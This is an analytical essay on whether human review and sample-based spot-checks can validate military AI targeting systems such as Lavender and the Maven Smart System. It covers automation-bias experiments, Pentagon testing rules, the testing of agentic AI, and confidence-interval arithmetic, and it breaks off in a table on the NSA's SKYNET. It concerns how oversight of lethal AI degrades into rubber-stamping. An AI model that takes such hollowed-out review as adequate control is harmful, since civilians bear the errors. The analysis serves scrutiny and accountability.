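The 20 seconds were for confirming that the target was a man. Abraham explains that the army treated a woman on the list as a probable machine error, because Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings. This check can catch an error that leaves a woman's voice or name in the file, but if the person is a man, it misses the other mistakes the officers recalled, such as a shared name or a second-hand phone. It also misses a man who left Hamas years ago.

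According to the senior officer B., phones caused most of Lavender's mistakes. A Hamas member would give his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, and the army would then bomb that person at home with his family. A reviewer can catch this error only by finding out who is using the phone now, so spending two minutes rather than 20 seconds confirming the user's sex would not help.

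If one in ten of the wrongly marked people was a woman, and the officers caught all of these women, 3,330 wrong names would remain. The list's accuracy would rise from 90 percent to 90.9 percent. B. said that he added nothing as a human apart from a stamp of approval.

He also said that the short check became the protocol after staff realised that Lavender was right most of the time. The official position treats the review as a safeguard in case the software is wrong, but in B.'s account the review was shortened because staff trusted the software. That left the software's own accuracy as the only safeguard, although the army claimed to have two.

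The Israeli army denies that its analysts worked this way, and its denial has some support. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say the early reports of decisions made in seconds are probably wrong. Citing 2024 reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If they are right, nobody outside the army knows how long the reviews took. But commanders who accept a confidence level in advance are setting the threshold, and a lenient threshold leaves more wrong names for the reviewers to find.

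### A thousand targets a day

The American figures cover output but not review time. The total was 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. It passed 2,000 by March 5, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and 5,500 by March 11, according to DefenseScoop. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models, and 5,000 a day with them.

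The 5,000 figure probably measures capacity. CSIS traces the claim of a fivefold increase in speed to an anonymous official in Manson's book, and the strikes reported up to March 11 average fewer than 500 a day. A good review would also discard some targets, so more would be processed than struck.

Five thousand a day is one every 17 seconds, which sounds very like the Lavender review. The comparison is misleading, because many people can review targets at the same time. The time available for each target depends on how many of them there are:

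| Reviewers on duty around the clock | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 200 | 4 hours 48 minutes | 58 minutes |

The 18th Airborne Corps used a targeting cell of roughly twenty people in its exercises. The US military may have had far more people at work on Iran, and they may have examined many of the targets before the war began, so the strike totals don't prove that anyone approved targets without properly reviewing them. But the totals do mean that a promise of human review is worth much less without the number of reviewers. Manson told Hendrix that outsiders couldn't judge whether the military vets its targets adequately unless it disclosed how long it takes over each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target.

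She reports that the people who built the Maven Smart System described a decision process with six points at which a human was involved. In 2023 and 2024, with the software, computers replaced the human at three of those points, and the human became a supervisor at a fourth. People still made the final decision to strike, but they had done less of the work leading up to it and so had fewer chances to notice that something was wrong. According to GZERO, the artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept" again and again could see little of why the machine had flagged each target.

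### Experiments on automation bias

Many critics assume that human review is worthless because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it better than one's own judgment. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

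Two recent experiments on military samples suggest that automation bias is weaker than the critics assume. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task. The cadets were less than half as likely to make an automation bias error by trusting mistaken advice, according to Defense One (2026), and they scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

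There were good reasons to expect the reverse, since officers in a hurry may delegate more to a machine, and an average officer may not know enough about AI to see where it fails. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training, which includes work with AI, probably explains the better result, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also volunteers answering a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, for a tiny amount of course credit. The figure "less than half as likely" is relative to civilians, so it doesn't show how many wrong targets a cadet would let through.

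The order of the task may also have helped them. A cadet who has already decided that a vehicle is friendly has an opinion to defend when the algorithm labels it hostile, whereas a Maven user sees the yellow box before forming an opinion.

The other study used people much closer to the Lavender case. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). The abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information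 came from human intelligence officers than from the system, but more detailed information closed the gap. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This is evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve anything a computer puts in front of them, and it deserves more weight than that assumption. But it measures willingness to approve, and a safeguard also requires reviewers to tell correct targets from incorrect ones. If reviewers reject an extra fifth of the machine's proposals, correct and incorrect alike, the share of correct targets on the list stays the same. The comparison with human intelligence officers is also demanding only if reviewers examine the officers' work properly. A reviewer who approves targets from colleagues and from software equally, without checking either, shows no automation bias in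 this design.

The added explanations might help a reviewer see which proposals are sound, or they might make every proposal more convincing, including the wrong ones. An experiment can also hardly reproduce the pressure that B. described, with superiors shouting at officers to bring them more targets.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers get less practice at finding mistakes when there are few to find. An officer who reviews 30 names a day will see about three wrong ones if the system's precision is 90 percent, but only one every three days or so if it is 99 percent. Better software makes fewer wrong proposals, but it may also make reviewers more likely to miss those that remain.

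### The hearing in Washington

Critics raised the question of time before Congress on September 16, 2026. The notice for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

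A reviewer can approve a target with a click, but authenticating it means establishing that the building or person is what the system identified it as, which may require a second source, a fresh image or a phone call to another unit. Cooper's statement guarantees approval, but it would satisfy the witnesses only if his reviewers also had the time and means to authenticate targets.

Nobody on the witness list spoke for the armed forces. Their answer is still the one Cooper and Hegseth gave in the spring, that people make the decisions and the military follows the law. By then, congressional Democrats had asked whether AI contributed to the February strike on a school in Minab, Iran. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted that nobody had confirmed whether it did.

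The hearing added testimony but no measurements. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* likewise warns that people may rely too much on the system, and says that officers "supposedly" review every target. Supporters' assurances are also untested. In an NPR interview with Burnett and Kelly (2026), Manson said people had told her that the military can limit the potential for error fairly well, and that she thought this needed continual testing.

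### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A military could test its reviewers by having a separate team insert proposals it knows to be wrong, unmarked, into the normal stream and count how many the reviewers reject. The team would also insert proposals it knows to be right, because reviewers who reject everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The two counts would supply r and a in the formula above. The team would have to block the planted targets after review, so that no approval could lead to a strike.

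The 18th Airborne Corps has done something similar. Cogbill described observers watching analysts as they agree with the system that an object is a tank, with a new baseline every 90 days. If the observers know what the object is, they can measure how often analysts accept false labels. But analysts are likely to be more careful than usual when someone is watching, and Cogbill gave no rejection rate.

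Planted errors also have to resemble the errors the software makes. Suppose a team tested the 20-second Lavender check with 100 women and 100 men carrying second-hand phones. The officers would reject all the women and none of the men, and their 50 percent score would make the check look like a useful safeguard. Since the real errors were mostly of the second kind, the check would stop very few of them. The test should therefore give a separate rate for each kind of error, at the pace reviewers keep in wartime. It should also use few enough planted cases that reviewers do not start looking for them.

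Cooper's and Hegseth's assurances don't include the rate at which reviewers reject errors, and neither do the Israeli army's statements. If reviewers working at full speed rejected nine in ten realistic errors, the two militaries would have a strong case that the software's accuracy is secondary. If reviewers rejected one in ten, a list that was 90 percent right before the review would be about 91 percent right after it.

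## The case that a spot-check cannot validate a targeting system

Critics of the Lavender check hold two views. Some think no accuracy rate can justify using a machine to mark people for attack, so they would have an army stop using Lavender to nominate people, even if the check were better. Test engineers are willing to rely on a sample, but only as part of a test planned before anyone saw results, so they would have the army test Lavender again and keep using it if it passed.

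### Why some critics reject any percentage

The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian. Human Rights Watch argues that a system like Lavender, which scores a whole population for suspicion, creates the opposite presumption, much as predictive policing erodes the presumption of innocence. Human Rights Watch does not discuss the 90 percent figure, but its reasoning would apply to any such figure.

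Human Rights Watch also objects to how the system learns. In February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence division, presented a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which the algorithm compares people the army already suspects with everyone else, whose status nobody has confirmed. Human Rights Watch calls much of this "unsubstantiated guesswork".

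The mathematics of the method supports the complaint. The algorithm can estimate how likely it is that a person with a given record is already on the army's list of suspects. If that list is a random selection of all militants and contains nobody else, then:

Probability of being a militant = probability of being on the list / share of all militants on the list

Suppose the algorithm puts someone's chance of being on the army's list of militants at 20 percent. If the list includes a quarter of all militants, he is 80 percent likely to be one. If it includes half of them, he is only 40 percent likely to be one. According to the senior officer B., Israel did not know who the junior operatives were before the war, so it could hardly have known what share of militants it had listed.

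A spot-check lets staff count how many of the flagged people are militants without interpreting the scores, but the count requires an agreed definition of a militant. Human Rights Watch points out that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups. If the army trained Lavender on a similarly broad definition and its reviewers applied the same one, they could count a flagged human rights worker as a correct answer. A perfect spot-check result would then show only that the reviewers' judgments matched the software's output.

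Attackers must also take all feasible precautions before an attack, and calculating an error rate for the whole list is not a precaution for any individual on it. Human Rights Watch says these tools encourage people to rely on them too much "by appearing to be accurate and unbiased". The army reportedly stopped requiring officers to look at the raw intelligence after the check showed 90 percent accuracy, which is consistent with this concern.

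This view is much more persuasive for systems that score people than for those that detect objects, because people agree on what a tank is. It also applies to analysts working by hand, who have to judge membership from phone records and acquaintances too. If disputed membership makes Lavender's error rate meaningless, it makes theirs meaningless as well. Some critics might accept this and oppose all attacks based on such evidence. Human Rights Watch reaches a narrower legal conclusion, that Israeli forces would violate the laws of war if they acted on the output without enough scrutiny or additional information and harmed civilians as a result. This does not rule out a tool that only supplies leads.

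A bad result on a spot-check can still disqualify a system, even if a good result can't validate it. If reviewers who shared the army's broad definition rejected half the names, the army would have a good reason to stop using the system.

### What test engineers would accept

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the moderate view fairly completely. It covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, which means testing them in conditions like those in which troops will use them. It calls for testers to use statistics, so it does not rule out sampling, but its requirements guard against several ways in which a count made in good faith can mislead.

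Testers must define the conditions of use and collect evidence across all of them. Suppose a model finds 95 percent of vehicles in open desert and 50 percent under trees. A test with nine desert images for every woodland image would show a detection rate of 90.5 percent, which would mislead a unit fighting in a forest.

Staff also need to choose their measures and pass mark in advance. The test strategy has to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and each programme sets the required level. If staff don't choose in advance, they can keep checking until they get a result they like. If a system's true precision is 88 percent, a random sample of 400 has only about a 12 percent chance of showing 90 percent or more. Staff who run five such checks and report the best one have almost an even chance of reaching 90 percent.

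The same thing can happen during development, because the manual lets developers repeat the training until the model reaches the required level. It therefore separates the data into four sets:

- Training data teach the model, and testers may not use them to judge its operational performance.
- Validation data come from the same population, and developers use them to tune the model.
- Test data measure the finished model, and developers and testers share them.
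- Independent test data have no cases in common with the other sets, and testers keep them from the developers.

The independent test set also has to include unfamiliar and faulty inputs. A model can do well on cases it has seen and poorly on new ones, and developers who know the test cases can adjust the model to fit them.

In describing the Lavender check, Abraham doesn't say whether staff excluded the known operatives whose records had trained the system. Suppose these operatives made up 30 of every 100 people in the sample and reviewers counted all of them as correct. For the whole sample to reach 90 percent, the system would need to be right about 60 of the other 70, the new people it was used to find, or 86 percent. If known operatives made up 60 percent of the sample, accuracy on the new people would be only 75 percent.

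An independent test agency guards against generous marking. A team that built a system or depends on it may mark doubtful cases as correct, and doing so for five cases in a hundred raises the measured accuracy from 85 percent to 90. Programme managers must give the testers access to the training data and the model's specifications, because the testers could not find an overlap like the one above without them.

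The programme manager must write down what will trigger new tests after troops receive the system. Testers must also make sure that someone can detect data drift, a change in the incoming data that can make a model less reliable. Otherwise, people may keep quoting a test result that no longer applies. A change to the threshold would also be a reasonable trigger, since it can sharply lower precision even if the model stays the same. The army reportedly changed Lavender's threshold constantly.

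Such testing works best when testers know the right answers. For example, they can park a tank in a field and see whether the software finds it. To test Lavender in the same way, they would need a set of people whose status they knew, including confirmed civilians. Lavender's training method did not require any confirmed civilians. If engineers couldn't assemble that set, they should conclude that nobody can yet test the system properly. For software that scores people, the moderate view may therefore lead to the same advice as the stronger one.

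### What US rules ask for

The Pentagon's general rule on testing is Instruction 5000.89, issued in 2020. Official extracts in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) show that it requires cybersecurity tests to involve representative users and a realistic environment, including the help desk and the systems that exchange data with the one being tested. In late 2024 the Pentagon issued Instruction 5000.98, a newer policy on operational testing. It overrides any conflicting parts of the older rule, according to DAU's *DOT&E OT&E/LFT&E Instruction Overview* (2024), an event at the Pentagon's acquisition university. Manual 5000.101 applies the newer policy to AI.

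Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, distinguish these instructions and manuals, which set out what programmes must do, from guidebooks on how to do it. One guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers testing while a system is in development.

The manual has gaps that matter for targeting. It does not apply to generative AI, so it doesn't cover the large language models now in the Maven Smart System. It also describes the systems it covers as ones whose AI enables "autonomous decision-making". A programme office might argue that this excludes software that only proposes targets, although the manual's glossary defines an AI-enabled system as any software that uses AI. Each programme also sets its own pass mark, so a targeting system with a precision of 60 percent could pass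 if the programme required no more.

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined how well the rules would guide a real programme office. They invented a programme called Targeting AI, which combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. They followed it through the planning stage of the Pentagon's process for buying software and did the same with an ordinary flight planner for comparison. Of the five areas they examined, only testing had explicit guidance for the AI programme. The guidance was partial in the other four, which included data, updates and human oversight.

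Even for testing, the programme office would have to look beyond the core documents. Lugo and Davis found Instruction 5000.89 and the main instruction on software acquisition less specific about acceptance criteria for AI, such as how well a system with variable results must perform and in which conditions. The details are in supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. An office that misses this guidance may test the AI much as it would test the flight planner. A few correct routes are good evidence that a flight planner works, because it always gives the same route for the same data, but a detector that finds one tank may still miss the next one under cloud.

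The study has weaknesses. One analyst assigned all the grades, and the study examined documents instead of actual programmes. Its list of documents also omits Manual 5000.101, which covers measures of performance and triggers for new tests. The gap may therefore be smaller than the study found. But the manual leaves each programme manager to write those triggers, which supports Lugo and Davis's complaint that offices don't know how large a decline in performance should lead to action.

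### AI agents and test results that expire

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked whether existing methods could fulfil such a promise. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, identified eight assumptions behind the practices, and concluded that AI agents weaken all eight.

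An agent with a memory can change without an update, which undermines the assumption that a test result stays valid until somebody changes the system. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch officer to the next. It also passes on its own earlier guesses without marking them as guesses, and these influence what it does next. Because the version number hasn't changed since the test, nothing prompts anyone to test the agent again.

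Testers also assume that they can group similar cases and check a few from each group. In another scenario, an agent proposes two moves. One sends a maintenance unit to a different support area, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester might put both moves in the group "reassign a unit", check only the harmless one, and approve the whole group.

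Richard and colleagues think testing can still support narrower claims. Testers might show that an agent works within a defined mission, that it reaches plausible answers by valid steps, that software blocks certain dangerous actions, and how much its results vary between runs. They suggest giving test evidence an expiry date. They inferred most of the problems from documents and from how agents work, without running experiments, and their study excludes classical machine learning, so it is not evidence about Lavender. But for an agent with a memory, even a perfect spot-check of last month's proposals would be weak evidence about next month's.

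### How far the Pentagon applies its rules

The Pentagon's main independent tester is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E. It reviews test plans and reports to Congress and the defence secretary on whether systems work in realistic conditions. In 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth cut back the office. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked him to justify the "steep cuts" and his decision to classify weapons reports that used to be unclassified.

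DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows that the office was still overseeing 173 systems in September 2025 and approved 87 test plans during the fiscal year. It judged the testing adequate for 16 of the 26 systems it evaluated, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. Reasons for the shortfalls included a lack of operational testing before early fielding, and test versions that differed from the ones troops received. The proportions were similar over the previous nine years, but the fiscal year ended in September 2025, so they are poor evidence of how the cuts will affect testing.

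The office's record is a good argument for independent testing. Over those nine years it found only 89 of 167 systems, or 53 percent, operationally effective. Most were conventional weapons and equipment, so the figure does not show how often AI fails. But many systems that reached operational testing could not fully do their job, and an army that had relied on its developers' results might have found this out in combat.

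DOT&E now plans to overhaul its manuals and to reduce or eliminate the separation between tests by contractors, developers and operational testers. Earlier cooperation can reveal faults while they are cheap to fix, but it could also weaken the rule that testers withhold their independent data from developers. It is not yet clear whether the new manuals will preserve that rule.

The report's index of programmes has no entry for the Maven Smart System. DOT&E may have tested the system in secret or under another name, but the report gives no precision or recall figure for it. The 18th Airborne Corps's 90-day retests are closer to what the engineers want than a single spot-check is, but the corps was testing software it uses and helped develop.

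### The reply from those who favour speed

According to DOT&E, rapid fielding is a top priority for Hegseth. Those who share this priority can point out that the Lavender check used real people from a real list, while formal tests have artificial elements. Under Manual 5000.101, even the independent test set may consist of synthetic data and use existing planning scenarios. DOT&E's own list of shortcomings includes unrealistic conditions on test ranges and unvalidated computer models. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correspond directly to performance in operations.

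This is a fair objection to relying on a laboratory score alone. Live cases can reveal problems that no scenario writer thought of, and the manual extends testing into operations. But a tester who creates an artificial case knows the right answer, an advantage the Lavender sample lacked. The manual also requires testers to identify which data are synthetic and to validate their simulations. A good evaluation would use artificial cases to test whether the system and its reviewers can recognise known errors, and live cases to check whether the artificial ones were realistic.

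The other argument for speed is that delay can kill people, which is sometimes true but assumes that the system will save more people than its errors kill. That is one of the things a test is supposed to establish. If Maven does spot bystanders faster than analysts do, keeping it out of use for a year could kill civilians. CNAS wants more efficient testing partly because a failed test of an uncrewed vehicle puts fewer people at risk than a failed test of a crewed one. Delaying Lavender, however, would have spared some of the people it had wrongly marked.

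The Israeli army could have kept using Lavender as an auxiliary tool, as officers did during the first two weeks of the war, while another unit tested it. Several of the engineers' requirements would have added very little time to a check that staff were carrying out anyway. Staff could have written down a pass mark before opening the first file, left out the people whose records had trained the system, and repeated the check whenever the army lowered the threshold. Urgency is some reason to skip a full operational test that takes months, but almost no reason to skip these steps.

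## How much a sample of several hundred targets can show

If staff drew the names truly at random and the reviewers never made a mistake, 300 files would be enough for a fair estimate of the share of the list that was right, even though the list reached 37,000 names and 300 is less than one percent of that. All the calculations below depend on these two generous assumptions, which leave chance as the only source of error.

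Abraham gives no exact sample size. The figures of 300 and 500 used here are assumptions, chosen because either could pass for "several hundred".

### Why the length of the list hardly matters

If one name in ten on a list is wrong, a name drawn at random has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, whether the list holds 37,000 names or 370,000. Three hundred draws produce 30 wrong names on average, and the count varies around 30 by almost the same amount for both lists. The length of the list matters only when the sample covers a large part of it, because few unchecked names then remain to be uncertain about.

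| Names on the list | Margin of error for a sample of 300 |
|---|---|
| 600 | ±2.4 points |
| 3,000 | ±3.2 points |
| 37,000 | ±3.4 points |
| 370,000 | ±3.4 points |

The margin of error is half the width of the 95 percent confidence interval, in percentage points. The same margin represents about 1,250 people on a list of 37,000 and about 12,500 on a list of 370,000.

### The interval around 270 out of 300

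Statisticians have several formulas for the confidence interval around a proportion. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, another page of the handbook that explains acceptance sampling, recommends one that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

Interval = [p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the share of the sample that reviewers found correct, n is the number of files, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. If reviewers confirm 270 of 300 names, the calculation runs as follows:

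1. The observed share p̂ is 0.9, and z² is 3.84.
2. Adding z²/(2n), which is 0.0064, to p̂ gives 0.9064.
3. The square root comes to 0.0176, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.0345.
4. The divisor, 1 + z²/n, is 1.0128.
5. The lower limit is (0.9064 − 0.0345) / 1.0128, or 86.1 percent. The upper limit is (0.9064 + 0.0345) / 1.0128, or 92.9 percent.

If staff repeated the check many times with fresh samples, about 95 in every 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true share. On a fixed list of 37,000 names, the interval corresponds to roughly 2,600 to 5,150 people wrongly marked, with the earlier section's estimate of 3,700 near the middle.

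With 450 correct out of 500, the interval is a little narrower, at 87.1 to 92.3 percent, or about 2,850 to 4,800 people.

The simpler formula in most textbooks is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 270 out of 300 it gives 86.6 to 93.4 percent, so the choice of formula makes little difference here. It matters more when the sample is small or nearly everything in it is correct. If reviewers confirmed 30 names out of 30, the simple formula would give an interval from 100 to 100 percent, even though 30 files can't prove that the whole list is correct. Wilson's formula would give 89 to 100 percent.

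Wilson avoided this by taking each possible true share in turn and asking whether the observed result would be surprising if that share were the real one, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on testing language models, explains. His interval contains all the shares for which the result would not be surprising. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often the common formulas produce an interval that contains the true value. The simple formula consistently did so less often than the intended 95 percent. Wilson's was usually within 2.5 percentage points of that target, and its worst result was 89 percent, with a sample of 11.

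All these formulas assume that the files are independent. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) notes that repeated measurements of one participant are not independent, and a targeting check could have the same problem if staff sampled groups instead of individual names. Ten men whom the system flagged because of one shared contact may all be militants or all be civilians. If staff drew 30 such groups of ten, and the system was right about everyone or no one in each group, the 300 files would carry only as much information as 30. If 27 of the groups were right, the interval would run from about 74 to 97 percent. The calculations here assume that staff draw individual names at random, which avoids this problem.

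### What 90 percent can prove about a pass mark

A commander usually has to decide whether a system is good enough, and even a sample that gives a decent estimate may not answer that question. NIST gives an example in which 13 percent of a sample of 200 items are defective. The true share could still be as low as 9.6 percent, so the sample does not prove that the supplier exceeded a limit of 10 percent.

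Suppose the Israeli army had required 88 percent of Lavender's names to be right, and reviewers checked 300 files. By the usual 95 percent standard of proof, confirming at least 274 names would show that the list met the requirement, and confirming 254 or fewer would show that it failed. Any result from 255 to 273, including 270 (90 percent), would show neither.

Whether the army may then use the system depends on who has the burden of proof. A result of 270 out of 300 is good enough if the army may use the system until someone shows that it falls below the required accuracy, but too low if someone must first show that it exceeds that accuracy. Statistics cannot be used to choose between these rules, though the second seems the natural one when naming the wrong person can get a family killed.

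### How many files a smaller margin takes

For planning, staff can turn the simple formula around and solve it for the sample size, where m is the margin they want:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / m²

At an expected share of 90 percent, it gives these sizes:

| Margin of error | Files to check | Margin on a list of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | about 385 | ±1,110 people |
| ±2 points | about 865 | ±740 people |
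| ±1 point | about 3,460 | ±370 people |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many files, because the margin is squared in the sample-size formula. At an hour per file, ten analysts working ten hours a day would need about four days to check the first sample and five weeks to check the last. Several hundred files are therefore a reasonable choice for an army that wants a result within days, and checking a few hundred more would make the overall figure only slightly more precise.

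Planners also have to guess the share of correct names before they begin. The required sample is largest when half the names are right, so a team with no idea of the share needs about 1,070 files to be sure of a three-point margin.

### Small groups inside the sample

An overall accuracy of 90 percent can hide a group for which the system does much worse, such as people whose scores are just above the threshold. If they make up a tenth of the list, a sample of 300 will contain about 30 of them. If reviewers confirm 24 of those 30, the estimated accuracy for the group is 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 63 to 90 percent. The system may be nearly as accurate for this group as for everyone else, or it may be wrong about more than one person in three. On a list of 37,000 names, the group would have 3,700 people, and between about 350 and 1,380 of them could be there by mistake.

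Checking many small groups for a weak one can also mislead, because a group may score low by chance. If staff divide the 300 files into ten groups of 30, and the system's true accuracy is 90 percent in each, there is still a slightly better than even chance that at least one group will score 80 percent or lower. An analyst who reported only that group would raise a false alarm, but one who dismissed every low score as luck would miss a real weakness.

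The remedy is stratified sampling, in which staff divide the list into groups, or strata, before they start and draw a separate random sample from each. They can then take more files from a small group than an ordinary sample would contain. In this invented example, they divide a list of 37,000 by score:

| Score | People on the list | Files in an ordinary sample, on average | Files in a stratified sample | Confirmed in the stratified sample |
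|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 22,200 | 180 | 100 | 96 |
| Middle | 11,100 | 90 | 100 | 86 |
| Just above the threshold | 3,700 | 30 | 100 | 66 |

Adding up the last column gives 248 out of 300, or 82.7 percent, which is too low because the sample contains far more low-scoring people than the list does. Staff have to weight each result by the group's share of the list:

0.6 × 96% + 0.3 × 86% + 0.1 × 66% = 90%

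The total number of files is the same as before, and the overall margin is slightly smaller, at 3.2 points. Staff have also learned that the system is right for only about 56 to 75 percent of the people just above the threshold. They could then raise the threshold or have analysts investigate everyone in the lowest band.

Stratifying also helps when only the overall figure matters. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) reports that earlier studies generally found that it estimates a classifier's accuracy better for the same labelling budget. The overall margin is smallest when staff check more files in groups that are large or have mixed results, because extra checks in a group that is almost entirely right barely reduce it. In the example, they would check 131, 116 and 53 files, for a margin of 3.0 points. They would then know less about the people just above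 the threshold, so they have to decide whether that knowledge or a smaller overall margin matters more to them.

Staff can use Lavender's own scores to divide the list even though they are testing those scores. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), a paper on measuring errors in the moderation of online posts, explains that a human still judges every sampled case, so a poor classifier can make the groups less useful but cannot bias the estimate.

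Stratified sampling requires staff to know which group each name belongs to before they check it. They could sort names by score, district or suspected rank, but not by whether a man is using a phone that used to belong to a militant. If the file showed that reliably, the system would presumably not have mistaken him for a militant. For errors of this kind, staff can get a better estimate only by checking more files.

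### When a check finds no errors

Some errors are so serious that a commander may want assurance that there are none. If reviewers check 300 files and find no aid workers, the full list may still contain some.

If a share p of the names were aid workers, the chance of drawing 300 names without finding one would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a share of 1 percent, that is about 5 percent. A larger share would make a clean sample less likely still, so 1 percent is roughly the highest rate that 300 clean checks leave plausible. The general version is known as the rule of three:

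Highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / number of checks with no such error

*Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it to judge whether a drug is safe. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned to include 1,250 patients. If none developed liver problems, the researchers could be 95 percent confident that the real rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

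On a list of 37,000 names, a rate of 1 percent would mean 370 aid workers wrongly marked. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, or 37 aid workers, the army would need to check about 3,000 files without finding one. Even a system with half that rate, 1 in 2,000, would have only about a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 checks without an error. If the test allowed one error, the army would need to check about 4,750 files.

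*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask, when a study reports finding no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same question applies to spot-checks because reviewers can make mistakes. If 3,000 checks find no errors, the system may be accurate, or the files may not show who is an aid worker.

### Counting the militants a system missed

To estimate recall, staff have to sample unflagged people, few of whom are militants. In the earlier population of 100,000, the system flagged 1,800 militants and missed 200 among 98,000 unflagged people. If staff checked 400 unflagged files and found no militants, the share of militants among unflagged people could still be as high as 0.75 percent by the rule of three, or 735 missed militants. Recall could then be between 71 and 100 percent. If they checked 4,900 files and found ten militants, the range would narrow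 to about 83 to 94 percent. That interval is still wider than the one 300 flagged files give for precision.

The uncertainty is greater for a population like Gaza's. If Lavender left about two million scored residents unflagged, and staff checked 300 of them without finding a militant, as many as 20,000 missed militants would still be plausible. If 33,300 of the 37,000 flagged people were militants, recall could then be as low as 62 percent.

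The paper on content moderation proposes stratified sampling for this purpose, since platforms have the same difficulty finding a few harmful posts among millions of harmless ones. An army could concentrate its checks on people who scored just below the threshold. If 3,000 of the population of 100,000 fell into that band, including 150 of the 200 missed militants, a sample of 600 from the band would find about 30 of them. The army could then estimate that the band contained between roughly 105 and 210 missed militants.

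If a sample of 1,000 of the other 95,000 people contained no militants, there could still plausibly be up to 285 among the 95,000, more than the system missed in total. These would be the militants with the lowest scores, whose behaviour looks least like that of known militants. They are probably the ones an army would most like to know about, and they are the hardest to count by sampling.

### SKYNET and its seven couriers

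The alternative is to test the system on militants whom the army already knows, but the number of known cases then limits what the test can show. This limit can be severe, as it was in a test by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 2015, The Intercept published leaked slides, dated June 2012, about a programme that searched Pakistani mobile phone records for people carrying messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces all 20 slides, and the ACLU's copy, also titled *SKYNET*, has a more legible table of results.

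The analysts had records of about 55 million phones, with 80 measurements of how each one moved and was used, but only seven phones known to belong to couriers. They trained the classifier on six of the seven and a random selection of ordinary phones, checked how highly it scored the seventh, and repeated this for each courier phone. They assumed that 100,000 phones picked at random did not belong to couriers, which is reasonable because couriers are so rare. They measured how many of those phones the classifier would flag at a threshold that missed half of the couriers.

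| Method | False alarm rate | Already monitored phones in the top 500 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
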